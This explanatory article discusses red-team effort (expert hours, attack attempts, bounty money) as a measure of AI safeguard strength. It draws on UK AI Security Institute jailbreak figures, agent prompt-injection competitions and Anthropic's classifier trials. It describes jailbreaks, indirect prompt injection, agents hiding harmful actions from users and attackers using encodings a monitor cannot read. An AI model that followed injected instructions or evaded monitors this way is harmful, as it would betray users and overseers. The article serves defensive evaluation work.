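# Red-team effort as a measure of safety margin in AI release decisions

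## What attack effort measures, and where the idea comes from

Attack effort is the number of hours, attempts or dollars that skilled testers spend before they get an AI model to do something its developer has forbidden. Developers and government institutes hire these testers before a release and record their effort. In 2025 and 2026 these records contributed to decisions about whether to release a model and to whom. The testers mostly seek help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where one determined user could do a great deal of damage. A large figure is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on who might attack and how long they would keep trying, which the testers do not measure.

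### Safeguards, red teams and jailbreaks

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect it with layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate models that read the request, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if the content looks prohibited. Monitoring is slower. Software and staff search past conversations for signs of abuse, and the developer bans the accounts responsible. Access limits reserve some capabilities for customers the developer has vetted. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also counts bounty programmes as a safeguard, since they pay outsiders to report ways past the other layers.

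The protection can vary by subject. A classifier may cover only biology, for example, leaving the same model hard to misuse on that subject and easy to misuse on another. Most of the layers also depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusals, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses that people find.

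A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers and try to get past these safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model to give prohibited help. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain, though each organisation sets its own threshold for "most". A long project, such as building a weapon, raises many questions. An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one for each question, but would need to find a universal jailbreak only once. A narrow jailbreak is enough for an attacker who is missing only one answer, so the effort needed to find a universal one doesn't indicate how much effort that attacker needs.

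The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. If every system can be broken, the existence of a jailbreak does not distinguish a well-defended system from a poorly defended one. The effort required still can, since the institute's testers needed 10 minutes with one model and over 7 hours with another.

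### Hours, attempts and money

Expert time is the number of hours that skilled testers work, usually until they find the first universal jailbreak. It is easy to understand, and it reflects the human ingenuity that a new attack takes. It leaves out any computing the testers used and what they already knew, which may include years of practice on earlier models. It also leaves out the time needed to reuse a jailbreak, which may be only minutes. If the developer exempts testers from account bans, as it may have to so that they can finish their work, the hours reflect only the protections that act quickly, not slower ones such as bans.

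Counting attempts suits automated attacks and large competitions. The results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited output under a stated scoring rule. A low rate gives less assurance when attempts take little effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Counting attempts also gives a prompt that took a week to devise the same weight as one that took ten seconds, and it doesn't account for the chance that a real attacker would lose the account after the fifth try.

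Money puts labour and computing on one scale, which neither of the other units can do. But prices depend on the market. What a company pays contractors or offers as a bounty reflects their wages and other opportunities, while a hobbyist charges nothing. The price per jailbreak also depends on whether it includes failed searches.

All three units depend on a judgement about what counts as success. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor indicator of risk, because compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

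### Safety margin

For a release decision, the safety margin is how far the effort an attack needs exceeds the effort the attackers of concern would put in. Red-teaming provides an estimate of the effort needed, but an estimate of what those attackers would put in has to come from elsewhere.

The same red-team result can imply different safety margins against different attackers. Suppose a red team needs 20 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak. Against an equally skilled person who gives up after 3 hours, the safeguards hold with a margin of 17 hours. Against four such people who would each work on the problem for a month, about 640 hours in all, the safeguards fall short by 620 hours. Attackers' skills will also differ in practice. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack, which would widen the margin against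 novices by a factor that cannot be calculated from its red-team result alone. If somebody posts the jailbreak online, the effort needed drops to the time it takes to find and copy it, so the margin can disappear overnight with no change to the model.

"Safety margin" also has a second meaning. A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it starts to block. A low threshold blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which the developer accepts so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this band of deliberately blocked requests its "safety margin"; it is called the classifier margin here. The classifier margin is an amount of refused traffic and doesn't measure attack effort. Widening it may well raise attack effort, but the developer would have to test by how much.

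### Safes and smartcards

Safe makers have long rated their products by attack effort. The *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), from ULSE, the standards body of the American testing organisation UL, defines classes such as TL-15, in which the number stands for minutes. In the test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled attackers try to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The safe passes if it holds out for 15 minutes of "net working time", which counts only the time the tools are in use. The same vendor's *UL Rated Safes* adds that the testers see the drawings and plan their attack beforehand, and that the body of a TL-15 safe has to last only 5 minutes. The 15 minutes are therefore how long the door, which is the strongest side, must withstand prepared experts.

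A buyer can compare those minutes with, for example, the time until a guard arrives. The comparison assumes that the burglar has to work on the spot. A sister standard on security containers therefore requires a container in the 10-minute class to weigh at least 750 pounds or come with hardware to anchor it, according to a checklist from the testing company Intertek. A burglar who can carry the box home has no time limit. The closest AI equivalent is a model with published weights, which an attacker can work on in private for as long as he likes.

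Computer security uses a more elaborate score, called "attack potential". Laboratories rate attacks this way under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the five factors: elapsed time, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives the general rules, and specialists adapt the factors to particular technologies, as in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

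Each factor earns points. In a comparison by the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026), the general scale for time runs from 1 point for an attack that takes less than a week to 19 for one that takes more than six months. The scale for expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts. The smartcard version scores an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds the two scores, on the grounds that both phases make up the complete attack.

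Expert time up to the first jailbreak covers only the work of finding an attack, while the smartcard points also count the work of repeating it. Suppose several experts with the most sensitive inside knowledge needed over four months to find an attack. On the ranges that GlobalPlatform gives, those three factors earn 6, 7 and 9 points, or 22 in all. If a layman can then repeat the attack within a day from public information, repetition adds 3 points, for a total of 25. Only those 3 points describe the next attacker's task.

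The Common Criteria also set in advance the level of attack potential that evaluators test a product against. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test beyond that level, and they report weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit as residual vulnerabilities. A certificate therefore covers both parts of a safety margin, at least coarsely: the attack effort the product withstood and the attacker it is expected to face. A red-team figure for an AI model, on its own, covers only the effort.

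### Effort as a counterpart of time

Points and minutes give a ranking. A group of British researchers wanted a probability. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability engineering, where engineers describe a machine by the distribution of its time to failure. Time is the wrong variable for deliberate attacks, they argued, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. They put the attacker's effort in its place. If E is the effort spent up to the next breach, the "security function" is

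R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. From it follow quantities such as the mean effort to breach. To learn how likely a breach is within a year, the owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year. Littlewood and colleagues kept this second process separate, because it belongs to the environment and is hard to observe. It is the half of the safety margin that red teams do not measure. They noted that cryptographers had long made an informal comparison of the same kind, setting the cost of reading a secret against its value to the attacker.

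In the simplest model, breaches occur at random, and the probability that a system withstands effort e is R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the breach rate per unit of effort. If the mean time to breach is ten hours, an attacker who spends one hour succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred independent attackers who each spend an hour is almost certain to succeed. The model therefore gives a hundred one-hour attacks the same chance of a breach as one hundred-hour attack. Littlewood and colleagues thought this was naive. Attackers try their best ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as those ideas run out, but they also learn about the system, which raises it. Different attackers also tend to have the same ideas, so their attempts are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues were also unsure whether R(e) falls to zero as effort grows, because there might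 be some probability that a system withstands unlimited effort.

They called for experiments with "tame" attackers, and *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot. Final-year engineering students at Chalmers University in Gothenburg attacked a working network of 22 Unix workstations, on which they already had ordinary accounts. The researchers defined effort as a combination of education, skill, experience, time, money and other resources. Because they couldn't combine these into one number, they recruited attackers of similar expertise. They also distinguished their experiment from the work of "tiger teams", an older name for red teams, which tried to find weaknesses rather than behave like real attackers. For the same reason, the hours a developer's red team spends may not predict how much effort real attackers would need.

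*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) drew on later experiments to propose that attackers pass through a learning phase, a standard phase in which they apply known methods, and an innovative phase in which they have to invent new ones. Success was likely only in the standard phase. The times between breaches in that phase fitted an exponential distribution, which suggested that the mathematics of reliability might also apply to security. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributed breaches in the learning phase to luck. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) later modelled the expected time to compromise as a function of the attacker's skill and the system's known weaknesses.

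AI models lack much of what made these measurements workable. The Chalmers students produced enough breaches to fit a distribution, but a red team that stops at its first universal jailbreak has observed E only once. If the safeguards are good, that jailbreak probably came from the innovative phase, for which the 1997 result gives no simple curve. It is also easier to agree on whether a safe has a six-square-inch hole than on whether an answer is dangerous. The tested system can change too, because a developer can strengthen or weaken a hosted model's classifiers after the test. Cracking one safe doesn't open any others, but a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy and use against the same model. For connected devices, GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale in this way "catastrophic".

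### Where a figure enters a release

According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In such a case, the argument for release depends largely on how strong the safeguards are. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, according to the same report. These documents describe how developers plan to manage such risks. A framework may include release criteria, which a developer must meet before it releases a model or makes it available to more users. Many developers also use staged deployment, in which they release a model first to a few trusted testers, then to selected customers and then to the public, with a decision at each step.

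Developers can use a red-team figure at several of these points. While building the safeguards, they use it to compare versions, fixing the weaknesses testers find and then having them test again. Before launch, it can serve as a release criterion, if the developer has said in advance how many hours are enough, or as one input to a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. If the developer considers opening the model to a larger group, the figure may need revision because more users means more potential attackers. After release, if an outsider reports a jailbreak, the developer has to judge how much skill and time it took to find before deciding whether to patch the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

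## The UK AI Security Institute's expert-hours figures

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the leading developers, so it can make comparisons that a developer testing only its own models cannot. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a few expert-hours figures without naming the models. These figures suggest that experts now need hours to break the best-protected models, while earlier models took minutes. The size of the improvement is much less certain because each comparison uses only two measurements.

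### How the institute runs a test

Developers give the institute's testers access to models through a programming interface, in some cases before public release. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes one test session. Four experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it answered. The testers tell the developer about the weaknesses they find, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back.

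For several of its comparisons, the UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to find a "strong" universal jailbreak, one that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at the institute, compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. A single forbidden answer therefore does not count, nor does a jailbreak that makes the model comply but garbles its answers. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check how close to the unprotected model's accuracy a jailbreak must come.

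The UK AI Security Institute says developers sometimes give it access to a model whose safeguards differ from those on the released version. The expert-hours figure understates the released version's protection if that version has an extra classifier, and overstates it if the developer relaxes a classifier before launch.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps for developers. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, which outside parties either collect or review. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear after release. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Red-team hours belong to the third step. The Trends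 Report gives those hours but not the first step's statement of what each model's safeguards must achieve, so a reader can rank the models by effort but cannot tell which had enough protection.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known result compares how much expert time testers needed to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first model took 10 minutes. The tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The second model took over 7 hours and required a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute describes the difference as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort.

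The 10-minute and 7-hour figures cover different work. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had already spent inventing the attack on the first model, while the 7 hours include the time spent inventing the attack on the second. In the terms of the smartcard scheme, the first figure mostly measures the effort of repeating an attack, and the second mostly measures the effort of finding one.

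The comparison is still informative, because an attacker who only knew the public method could break the first model. The testers presumably tried public methods on the second model too, and developed a new one because those failed. For an attacker who can search the internet but can't invent a jailbreak, whether a public method works may matter more than the number of hours.

The government described the result more broadly than the institute had. Its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described an increase "between model generations" and called it a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute had written only that "certain" models were improving. It did not identify the companies, so readers cannot tell whether the second model is a successor to the first or a competitor's product. When the institute gave the same comparison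 in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it warned that the progress "is not universal".

### Differences between developers, subjects and access

In each of three further comparisons, the institute's experts took about 5 hours to break the better-protected case and half an hour or less to break the other.

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
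| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Developer | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Subject of the requests, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (published weights) | 5 hours (hosted by the developer) | 15 |

The comparison between developers makes the 40-fold figure harder to interpret. The times for two recent models differed by a factor of ten on the same subject, biological misuse. If the two models behind the 40-fold figure also came from different developers, much of the gap could reflect which companies the institute compared rather than six months of progress.

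The comparison between subjects is the most useful of the three for a release decision because it holds the model constant. Davies gave the same figures in his talk, about 5 hours for biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. He attributed the difference to developers' investment in a narrow set of requests, and he thought it also explained why public impressions conflict. A developer can publish test results that make a model look very robust, and within days people post examples of it producing offensive text. Both can be accurate because they concern different subjects.

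The UK AI Security Institute gives another reason for the gap between subjects. If few legitimate requests resemble a category of misuse, a developer can block that category strictly without turning away many legitimate users. By this reasoning, cybersecurity is a harder case because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Safeguards also varied in coverage within a single category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An attacker making one of those requests needs no expert time, even if a universal jailbreak takes a day.

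As already described, publishing a model's weights gives attackers a head start. Some hosted interfaces give them a smaller one, such as those that let customers train the model further or that omit some safeguards. A developer that tests only its chat product therefore doesn't know how long its other interfaces would withstand attack. One alternative for models with published weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked for protein models, with little loss of other abilities, but that an attacker might undo it by training the model further.

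### How much the 40-fold ratio can support

The institute published no margin of error for the ratio, but a simple model gives an idea of how large one might be. The calculation below is an illustration. It assumes that the time experts need to break a model follows an exponential distribution, the constant-rate model from reliability engineering. Neither the calculation nor the assumption is the institute's.

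Call the mean times to a break μ₁ for the first model and μ₂ for the second. The institute observed one break of each, after 10 minutes and after about 420 minutes, a ratio of 42. The ratio of interest is μ₂/μ₁, and a single observed time can lie far from its mean. Dividing each observed time by its own mean gives two random quantities with the same standard exponential distribution. If they are independent, their quotient Q satisfies

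P(Q ≤ q) = q / (1 + q).

Setting this to 97.5% gives q = 39, and by symmetry the 2.5% point is 1/39. The 95% interval for μ₂/μ₁ runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. This interval barely excludes the possibility that the two models were equally hard to break, and it includes differences of more than a thousandfold.

A release decision depends more on how well the second model is protected than on the ratio. Under the same assumption, one break after 7 hours is compatible with a mean time to a break of anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours. A competent team would therefore expect to need anything from a morning to about seven weeks of full-time work to break the model's protection.

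The exponential distribution assumes that the times vary widely by chance, and the real times may vary less. If the logarithms of the times instead follow a normal distribution, and a typical repetition differs from the median by a factor of about 1.6, the interval for the ratio narrows to about 10 to 170. One break per model is not enough data to choose between the two assumptions.

Repeated tests by independent teams would resolve much of this uncertainty. If the ratio of the average times stayed at 42 and the exponential assumption held, three breaks of each model would narrow the interval to between 7 and 240, five to between 11 and 160, and ten to between 17 and 100. Five teams that each needed 7 hours would work 35 hours in total, about one person's working week. The teams would have to test the same version of the model without sharing ideas. One team couldn't repeat its own test,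 because it would already know how to break the model.

Such teams would also show how much the time depends on the tester and how many separate weaknesses there are, neither of which can be calculated from a single break. In particular, they would show whether the first model's 10 minutes depended on knowing the right public attack. If five teams found the same jailbreak, fixing it might raise the required effort considerably, but if they found five different ones, fixing any one of them would achieve little.

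Selection would remain a problem even with more repetition. The institute had evaluated more than 30 systems by then, though not all for safeguards, and it presented this pair as an example. A pair chosen to illustrate progress is likely to show more of it than a typical pair. Readers could judge the trend for themselves if the institute published the times for every model it had tested, even without naming the models.

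### Counting attempts instead

A competition can produce the many successful attacks that expert-hours tests lack. The security company Gray Swan AI ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants attacked agents, which are models that can act through tools such as databases and shopping sites. The organisers simulated the tools and the 44 settings in which the agents worked. In one setting, participants tried to make an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Participants could attack through the chat or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or message that the agent reads.

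The organisers hid the names of the models and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes could decide appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour that participants tried to elicit.

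These totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports higher average rates of 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, partly because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. A developer and a critic could therefore quote very different success rates for the same competition.

To estimate the number of attempts before a first violation, the organisers replayed a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. With 10 attacks per setting, the share was close to 100% for most models, and 10 to 100 were enough for nearly all. These counts apply to an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks. They exclude the month that participants spent building it,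 much as the 10 minutes for the institute's first model excluded the work of inventing the public attack.

A second competition suggests that the newest models were harder to break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week event in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scoring was stricter, since in most scenarios an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from about 200 attempts per success to about 12. The rules and scenarios had changed, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of the first competition.

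The average of 200 attempts per success also understates Claude Opus 4.5's robustness in some scenarios and overstates it in others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and they broke the model in 13 scenarios but never in the other 24.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the constant rate in the exponential model, because the count includes successes that reused an earlier idea, whereas the expert-hours tests measure the time to the first success. For several models the success rate rose after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and applied it again. A small number of skilled people also contributed a disproportionate share of the attacks. A steady rate across a crowd can hide individuals who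 succeed often and many others who hardly ever do, and a developer worried about one determined attacker needs to know about those who succeed often.

Participants had more help than attackers usually do, because they saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. Attackers who can adapt over several turns might do better. The competition has since become a series, and the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

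### Investment or capability

Davies recalled that when he started in this field, some people expected safeguards to improve by themselves as models became more intelligent, because smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. The institute has found little evidence for this. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into building, testing and deploying them, and on which of its models it chooses to protect most heavily.

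Part of the evidence comes from the first competition. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance to the selected attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions used as a rough measure of capability. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097), and more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same relationship in the second competition, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success (an R² of about 0.10).

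Neither result rules out an effect of capability. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, by the standard approximation, so a fairly strong protective effect remains possible. Among three Anthropic models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, as the optimists would expect, with rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from most to least capable. But a developer may also protect its best model most carefully, and these data cannot separate the two explanations. The competitions mostly tested whether agents follow rules about matters such as records and purchases, which is different from testing the classifiers that guard against biological misuse.

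The comparison within a single model, 5 hours for biological requests against 10 minutes for the other kind, is better evidence. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold gap, because the same model received both kinds of request. The cause must be specific to biology, and is probably the extra monitoring that developers have built for that subject. The timing also fits, since the improvement followed new training methods at OpenAI, new classifiers at Anthropic and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. However, the institute publishes no measure of what any company spent, so its claim about investment rests on what it has seen while working with developers.

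Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack. If a model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, an attacker can communicate with the model without the monitor detecting it. A developer that upgrades its model but keeps the old monitor could therefore lose protection it had previously measured, which would make red-team hours from the previous release a poor guide to the new one.

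### From compliance to harm

The 98% and 89% in the headline comparison are compliance rates, so they are subject to the institute's warning that the answers may have been wrong or of no use to a novice. Its stricter definition of a strong universal jailbreak addresses accuracy by comparing the answers with those of an unprotected model. Only an experiment with novices can show whether they could use the answers.

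Separately from its safeguard tests, the UK AI Security Institute has run experiments on how much AI models help novices. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Other studies at the institute found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results make it plausible that a jailbroken model would give real uplift. They don't show how often an attempt would end in harm, since making a weapon takes much more than a feasible protocol.

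The institute also has not published how long a novice would take to get past the safeguards. Its expectation that a novice would need far longer than the experts is reasonable for an attack that has to be invented. It is much less convincing for the model whose safeguards were bypassed in 10 minutes with a public method, because a novice would mainly have to find the method and follow it. The relevant measure for a release decision combines the chance that a novice gets past the safeguards with the uplift that follows, but no published test has measured both on the same people.

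A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would score these questions separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors give a jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards zero to three points on each of four counts: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily others can deploy it and how easily they can discover it. Expert hours would inform only the score for ease of discovery. The gain in capability matters most and sets upper and lower limits on the overall rating, so a jailbreak that yields nothing beyond existing tools rates low however easy it is to find. The forum was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

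Safeguards that take many hours to jailbreak also offer less protection when attackers can use a different model. The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling. It argues that strong protection on the most capable models can still delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. In mid-2026 the institute estimated that recent models with published weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leading hosted models in cyber skills, compared with mostly 6 to 10 months in 2025. Once a model with published weights catches up to a hosted model, an attacker can use it instead and remove its weaker safeguards in roughly the 20 minutes the institute measured.

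### Figures since December 2025

The institute said it would publish further editions of the Trends Report, but as of late October 2026 its list of posts did not include a second. Its red-team publications up to 23 November contain no newer comparison of expert hours. It has continued to test individual models, including OpenAI's newer releases and Claude Fable 5.

In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that Davies's team had broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. In the institute's earlier comparison, requests outside biology took about 10 minutes, so the longer time could mean that strong protection now extends to cybersecurity. It could also reflect a different developer or a different standard for success, and the article doesn't specify what the team counted as a break.

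Future figures will be harder to compare with those of 2025 because the testers' methods are changing too. Davies, who called expert time "a pretty rough metric", noted that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If a team with better methods still needs seven hours, the system is better protected than a seven-hour figure indicated before. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, expert hours can fall while the total cost of the attack, including computing, stays the same or rises.

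## Anthropic's classifier trials and the release of Claude Opus 4

The UK AI Security Institute's figures do not show how any developer used them, but Anthropic published both its red-team results and the argument for release that it based on them. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than earlier Claude models had. The trials suggested that even skilled people now needed days of work to find a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic did not use any number of hours of red-team work as a release criterion, and much of its argument concerned how quickly it could find and repair jailbreaks after release.

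### The invited trial

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the main safeguard, a pair of classifiers that screen the user's request and the model's answer. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing and can stop the answer partway. Anthropic trains both on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. If a new kind of misuse appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

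To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that recruits outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, most of them from a pool of 800 applicants that included professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over two months they tried to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

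An answer earned money if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Another language model scored the answers. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six across all their reports.

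The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports met the lower standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest. Participants also found it easier to satisfy the scorer than to defeat the classifiers. Some answers gained points just for being long, and when Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring answers, they judged that many would be of little use to an attacker.

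Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a weapons project with many steps to connect the partial successes to harm, but presented it only as an illustration. If the chance of getting a detailed answer is 60% per step, as it was for the most successful participant, and partial answers are worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because an attacker can ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

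Sharma and colleagues had no direct record of the participants' hours, so they estimated them from usage logs. They divided the logs into periods of equal length and counted a participant as working in every period in which he or she sent a query. They chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a paid survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is therefore at the cautious, low end of the range. It may still be too high, since participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

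The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. These broad refusals probably added to the effort participants needed, but the trial cannot show how much. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues tested that version only with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them.

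One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment and did not count it against the classifiers. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but an attacker would have obtained the text either way.

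### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for a week. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which accompanied the paper, reports the results. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it, spending an estimated total of more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic's headline figures cover only the 339 people who passed the first level. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

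Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, partly because its finder had to supply parts of the last answer himself. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in all.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, adds how long success took. All four winners needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The demonstration therefore supports several very different figures for attack effort:

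- 33 hours for the fastest winner
- 50 hours for the average winner
- 925 hours of collective work for each participant who cleared all levels
- 3,700 hours of collective work for the one universal jailbreak

The last two figures almost triple if the total includes everyone who tried. A developer estimating how long a capable attacker would need should start from the 50 hours, because the 3,700 hours also include the work of hundreds of people who failed.

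Two features of the demonstration made the participants' task easier than a real attacker's. An automatic scorer told them at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The scorer probably mattered a great deal. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question, according to Anthropic. Even those who had already answered seven spent at least three more hours on the eighth. A real attacker could check an answer only by consulting an expert or trying it in a laboratory.

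### Pooled and individual hours

A total of 3,000 hours can come from a thousand people trying for three hours each or from one person trying for 3,000 hours. The two are equivalent under the constant-rate model. The example table below shows how much the chance of at least one break can differ between them if people learn from practice or vary in skill.

| Assumption about the attackers | 1,000 people, 3 hours each | One person, 3,000 hours |
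|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: one break per 3,000 hours, whoever does the work | 63% | 63% |
| Learning: no chance in the first 30 hours, then one break per 100 hours | 0% | almost 100% |
| Skill: one person in 200 succeeds within 3 hours, the rest never do | 99% | 0.5% |

The total number of hours is the same in every cell. If learning matters most, a large crowd of casual testers can give a developer false confidence, because none of them works long enough to get good at attacking the system. A single tester can work for years and still miss a weakness that the right person would notice in an afternoon, if skill matters most.

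The demonstration looks more like the case in which learning matters. Its 339 participants worked for 11 hours on average, a third of the time the fastest winner needed. Without the four winners, who spent roughly 200 hours in total, the average falls to just over 10. Most participants therefore stopped after far fewer hours than any winner needed, and their results are weak evidence of what they would have achieved in a month. The winners' 50-hour average describes only the fastest successful attackers, because someone who needed 80 hours could hardly have finished within the one-week limit. The average would probably have risen if the contest had gone on.

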